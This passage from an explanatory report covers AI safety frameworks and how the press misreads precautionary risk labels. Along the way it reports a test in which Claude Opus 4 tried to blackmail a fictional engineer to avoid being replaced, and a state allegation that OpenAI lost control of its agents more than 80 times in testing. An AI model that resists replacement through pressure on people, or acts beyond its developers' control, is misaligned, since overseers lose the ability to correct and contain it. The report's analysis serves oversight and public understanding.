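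SB 53 fits the July attack poorly, which may be one reason to rely on broader laws. The state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

In the lawsuit, the state alleges that OpenAI published misleading safety statements, which assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but does not identify them in its summary of the case. The main allegations concern how OpenAI trained and tested its models, and do not depend on whether it should have released a particular model, labelled one Critical sooner or published a tier.

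The state still has to prove these allegations. OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

The state also claims OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed roughly a third of them. The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

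California is asking for court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of any improper gains, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. It would take 400 of these penalties to reach $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court orders could matter more than the money, because they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

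In the same month, four advocacy groups filed a private suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups argue that the companies' public warnings about catastrophe are true and that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent it. California, by contrast, argues that OpenAI's public reassurances were misleading.

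### Can outsiders enforce a framework by reading it?

Comparing a framework with a system card takes little time or money. The Midas Project found a possible breach within days of a release, without inside information. The comparison works best when the rule is precise. For example, xAI's framework banned releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing that rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, Gallagher reports. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, but it could not dispute that the score was over the limit.

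Few rules are that precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks and found many elements missing or poorly specified. The highest overall score was 34%. When a rule is vague, the company that wrote it also interprets it, and Gallagher points out that no independent body settles such disputes before a model ships. A regulator could change this by interpreting unclear promises against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts. Companies would then have a reason to write clearly, though they might also promise less.

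Some facts also can't be established from public documents. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had published no loss-of-control tier, but not whether it had assigned one. The figure of more than 80 incidents came from an official investigation and couldn't have been found by comparing published documents. Watchdog complaints are therefore probably most useful for helping authorities that can demand records decide which ones to request.

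This kind of enforcement can punish companies for being open. The best evidence against OpenAI in February was its own admission that its internal monitoring was inadequate for a safeguards report. If OpenAI had said nothing about the monitoring, the Midas Project would have had a weaker case. An attorney general could reduce this problem by treating a company more leniently when it discloses a departure from its rules before release, and more severely when investigators have to discover the departure themselves.

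## How do the press and the public misread precautionary labels?

Most people who hear that an AI model is "High risk" or "Level 3" probably hear it from the news and never read the system card. Journalists have to fit an uncertain finding into a headline.

The press can report a precautionary label accurately. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Perrigo wrote in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not certain the model posed severe bioweapon risks but had not ruled them out. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told him, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". The headline is also accurate because it describes the safeguards, which Anthropic had certainly added, rather than the model's capabilities. Other reports on the same models made several different errors.

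### "May have reached" becomes "has reached"

OpenAI wrote in July 2025 that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The next day, the headline of Nolan's Fortune article, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid…* (2025), presented the ability to help develop bioweapons as established. Nolan wrote in the second paragraph that the High label "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. The article included OpenAI's caveat a few paragraphs later, so anyone who finished it was correctly informed.

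OpenAI defines High by what a model can do, so a precautionary High label is easy to misread. A reporter who looks up the definition and applies it to the model will say the model has those capabilities, which OpenAI never claimed.

Sometimes only the headline omits the doubt. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) said in its first sentence that the model "might raise" the risk. Fortune (2025) omitted the doubt from its explanation of Anthropic's levels, writing that models in the third level "meet more dangerous capability thresholds". However, Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4, the only model at that level, met any of those thresholds.

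*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, preserved the uncertainty and was still easy to read. It explained that OpenAI saw a risk that the agent could help novices and was taking a precautionary approach.

### A model's ability becomes the product's risk

OpenAI's Boaz Barak distinguished the model from the product, writing that "an unmitigated ChatGPT Agent" could offer advice closer to that of an expert. Fortune's headline attributed that ability to the version customers use. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* went further by replacing capability with risk.

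Sherwood News' *OpenAI releases its answer to Claude Code* conflated the two ideas by calling GPT-5.3-Codex the first model with a "high capability" risk for cybersecurity, though it mentioned that OpenAI had added protections.

One Axios headline from December 2025 contains both mistakes. OpenAI had written that it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels of cybersecurity capability". Axios reported this as *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), changing "could reach" to "likely pose" and capability to risk. "Likely" had some basis, since OpenAI's scores on one hacking test had risen from 27% to 76% in three months and the company expected the trend to continue. But when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex two months later, it still did not know whether the model had reached High.

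### A set of precautions becomes a danger rating

Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) described Opus 4 as "Level 3 on the company's four-point scale, meaning it poses 'significantly higher risk.'" The Post Millennial then repeated the claim under the headline *Anthropic's new AI bot can deceive, blackmail humans, deemed 'significantly higher risk'*. The headline didn't say who had made that judgment, so readers could easily mistake it for an official finding.

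Under the policy then in force, an ASL Standard was, in Anthropic's words, "a set of technical and operational measures". ASL-3 therefore described the protections and did not specify the model's abilities.

Anthropic is partly responsible for the confusion. It wrote in its original 2023 summary that ASL-3 "refers to systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse". The company later changed what the levels meant but kept the name, and anyone who looked up the old explanation would have found support for Axios' reading.

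Anthropic named its AI Safety Levels after biosafety levels, and its newer definition of them works in much the same way. A biosafety level is a set of laboratory precautions, while a separate system of risk groups ranks microbes by how dangerous they are. A laboratory can handle an unfamiliar microbe at a high biosafety level without knowing how dangerous it is. AI developers have no separate, widely known scale for how dangerous models are, so people treat the precautions as a measure of danger.

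The labels also look more comparable across companies than they are. A reader who saw the word "critical" in coverage of both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon could miss that only OpenAI had reached a firm conclusion. In biology, the word also refers to different levels of ability, because Google's critical level is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical.

Some reports linked the ASL-3 label to the wrong danger. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* first linked the model's stricter treatment to behaviour like this, then correctly explained that ASL-3 concerned weapons. Digital Watch's *Anthropic flags serious risks in the latest Claude Opus 4 AI model* listed both the blackmail and help with bioweapons as reasons for the ASL-3 decision.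 Anthropic had described the new deployment measures as "narrowly focused" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A reader who accepted the link to blackmail would wrongly think that Anthropic had added filters against it.

### Precaution becomes recklessness

The day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, TechRadar published *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026), whose headline continued with "releases it anyway". The headline does not mention safeguards, so it suggests that OpenAI ignored its own warning. OpenAI's framework allows the company to release a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough.

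Axios had encouraged the same idea in December by describing Critical as the level "at which models are unsafe to be released publicly". If that were the rule, releasing Astra would have broken it.

Critics can reasonably doubt whether Astra's safeguards were good enough, but they need evidence about the safeguards themselves. A company's warning is not evidence that its safeguards failed.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026) explained the connection correctly. It reported that OpenAI "has determined" that Astra needed more protection before launch, and the firm verb was accurate this time because OpenAI had reached a conclusion about Astra. The article made a small error in implying that a model must meet both criteria for Critical, when either is enough.

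### Developers blur the line too

On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". In the system card published that day, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot be certain that it actually has these capabilities".

Altman may only have meant that this was the first model to get the High label. But most readers would take "hits" to mean that the model had reached the threshold, so a journalist could quote Altman accurately and still mislead people. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, quoted both Altman's statement and OpenAI's caveat about "definitive evidence". The two accounts were incompatible, and Goldman described the tight controls as reflecting OpenAI's view that the model "has crossed a new cybersecurity risk threshold".

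OpenAI was also inconsistent within the card, treating the model as "High capability" in biology in the introduction but writing "High risk" in a later section. It had used "High risk" the same way in the card for GPT-5-Codex. Journalists who confuse capability with risk are therefore sometimes repeating the developer's wording.

### Are the warnings marketing?

A company that warns about its own model also tells customers that the model is powerful and carefully managed. The headline of Crouse (2025), *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, presented the Opus 4 precautions in the way Anthropic's own marketing might.

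In April 2026, after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview over its hacking ability, critics charged more loudly that such warnings are mainly advertising. A sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and objected that Anthropic was praising a model others could not evaluate. This objection is the best argument for the charge, because people without access to the model are less able to check Anthropic's claims.

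By June, enough evidence was public for an outside review. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguished finding flaws in software from turning known flaws into working attacks, two skills that the announcement had mentioned together.

For attacks, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). The intervals overlap, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but Epoch AI considered the jump clear.

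It also found that some of the scepticism was understandable, because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the first benchmarks were also nearly saturated, which hid the stronger version's advantage.

The evidence on finding flaws was much harder to interpret. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, heavily checked software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI could not tell how much better the model was on a fixed budget, but thought its advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws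 were serious.

Epoch AI concluded that Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities were not just "hype". Some of its evidence came from Anthropic and its partners, but the UK government's AI Security Institute also found "a step up over previous frontier models" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Quinn, reporting on the institute's tests for the Scottish site Digit, emphasised that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, was "50/50" on the question, after critics called Wiblin's explainer video too alarmist.

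The review tested whether the warning was accurate, not why Anthropic gave it. A true warning can be good publicity, but it can also be expensive. OpenAI delayed full developer access to GPT-5.3-Codex, which probably cost it sales, although it also offered $10 million in credits for defensive work. In June 2026, as Sherwood News reported, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two newer models over national security concerns, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Officials cited a possible jailbreak, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's earlier warnings contributed. Outsiders can rarely establish a company's motive and will usually learn more by checking the claim.

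The Mythos evidence also can't settle whether companies exaggerate when they make precautionary designations. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had made a leap, which benchmarks can confirm or refute. With Opus 4, it claimed only to be unsure, and a company could exaggerate its uncertainty without anyone being able to detect it from benchmarks.

### "Not determined" becomes "safe"

The opposite mistake gets less attention but could be more dangerous. Anthropic had been unable to show that Opus 4 was safe enough to go without strict controls. RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* reported that the model "has not yet demonstrated a need for such strict controls", which is defensible if read very literally but sounds as if the company had looked for a danger and found none.

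IBTimes UK made a different substitution, reporting that there was no direct evidence that ChatGPT agent *had* enabled severe harm, whereas OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that it *could* help a novice cause such harm. The product had only just come out, so the absence of known attacks was almost no evidence about what it could do.

A reassuring remark about a different threshold can have the same effect. At the Opus 4 launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said models were "not at that threshold yet". According to Axios, he was talking about AI powerful enough to threaten humanity, a much higher threshold than the one Anthropic could not rule out for Opus 4.

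### What do readers actually understand?

The headlines don't show what readers came to believe. No published study appears to have tested how readers understand "treated as High", "cannot rule out" or "ASL-3", so nobody knows how common each misreading is.

Research on climate reports is the closest comparison. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its uncertain phrases fixed meanings, such as a probability of at least 90% for "very likely". In a 2014 study in *Nature Climate Change*, David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public in 24 countries understood these phrases. People took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought their answers closer to the intended meaning.

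If people read AI labels similarly, some will take "cannot rule out" to mean roughly even odds, even if the developer thinks the chance is 3%. Others may worry too little when the developer thinks the chance is 60%. Climate scientists can at least publish the range they mean, but AI developers usually have not published one.

Readers also misread the word "can." Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková found in 2013 that speakers use it for extreme outcomes, while listeners think those outcomes are fairly probable. A red teamer who writes that a model "can" help with a weapon may mean that it did so once, in the best of many attempts.

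Researchers could test the labels with a cheap survey experiment. They would give randomly chosen groups the same facts with differently worded labels, then ask how likely it is that the model has the ability the label refers to and whether the public version has safeguards.

### Wordings that are harder to misread

Until someone runs that experiment, developers can at least avoid the phrases that reporters have already misread.

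| Wording | Likely misreading | Clearer version |
|---|---|---|
| "We are treating the model as High" | It reached High | "We don't know whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. We have added the protections we would use if it could." |
| "High risk" | The product is dangerous | "Without safeguards, the model might be able to do this. The public version has safeguards." |
| "An ASL-3 model" | An official danger rating | "A model to which we apply our ASL-3 protections" |
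| "No definitive evidence" | It is safe | "Our tests could not show that the model has this ability, or that it lacks it." |
| "Hits High" | It reached High | "The first model to get our High safeguards for cybersecurity" |

A rough probability would also help. "We think there is a 10% to 40% chance that the model has this ability" is harder to misread as a claim that the model definitely has the ability or definitely lacks it, though a company should give a range only if it has some basis for one.

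Journalists can write an accurate headline by naming the action and the doubt or finding behind it. For Gemini 4 Argon, that might be "Google adds safeguards because it can't rule out dangerous hacking and biology skills". For Astra, it might be "OpenAI finds new model can break into well-defended systems, and limits who can use that ability".
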